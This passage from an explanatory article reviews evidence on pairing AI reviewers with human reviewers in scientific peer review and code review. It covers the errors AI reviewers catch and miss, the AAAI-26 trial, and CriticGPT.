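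Litvak's results suggest that different models can still complement each other. Three AI reviewers also cover more than one does, but less than three times as much. But if a journal already has one AI review, adding a human reviewer is likely to bring more new criticisms than adding another AI.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using AI reviewers alongside people, with the AI doing slow, detailed checks and people judging what it reports. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study praised AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code. One scientist admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. AI help is therefore especially valuable for finding flaws that readers can't find from the paper alone.

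People can judge better than AI reviewers whether an objection matters in a particular field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting certain technical details, but an expert explained that researchers at CERN normally keep these internal. The AI reviewers also complained that information was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper had not corrected a known bias in its pollution data, although the paper included an equation for doing so. A person can usually dismiss a complaint like this quickly by looking up the passage.

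Zhong and colleagues found that over 95% of AI agents' code review comments were about improving code or detecting defects, whereas human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and shared knowledge. The agents' code suggestions that programmers adopted tended to lengthen and complicate the code more than people's suggestions did, so a reviewer needs to judge an AI's proposed fix separately from the flaw it reports.

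The largest trial of AI and human reviewers reviewing together took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in the main review process received a clearly labelled AI review as well as human reviews. In a separate test, the system that wrote the AI reviews found 64% of 783 planted errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single request for a review.

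Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a voluntary survey, 47% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. The AI may often have confirmed what respondents already thought, or they may have dismissed correct criticisms. Since every paper received an AI review, the trial can't show whether people would have found fewer flaws without one.

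There is little evidence on how well people use what current AI reviewers find. OpenAI's contractors removed some of CriticGPT's invented problems without losing much of its coverage, but they reviewed short programs, apparently without time pressure. A reviewer facing dozens of comments on a long paper might reject real flaws along with the false alarms. It is also unclear whether people would catch the omissions that AI reviewers miss, because Litvak did not test human reviewers.

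People do not always find more flaws when they have access to AI. In the AI Replication Games, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams working without it. The ChatGPT teams used 2024 models, and a better AI reviewer might have reversed the result. But a better reviewer would also have left fewer flaws for the team to find unaided, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.
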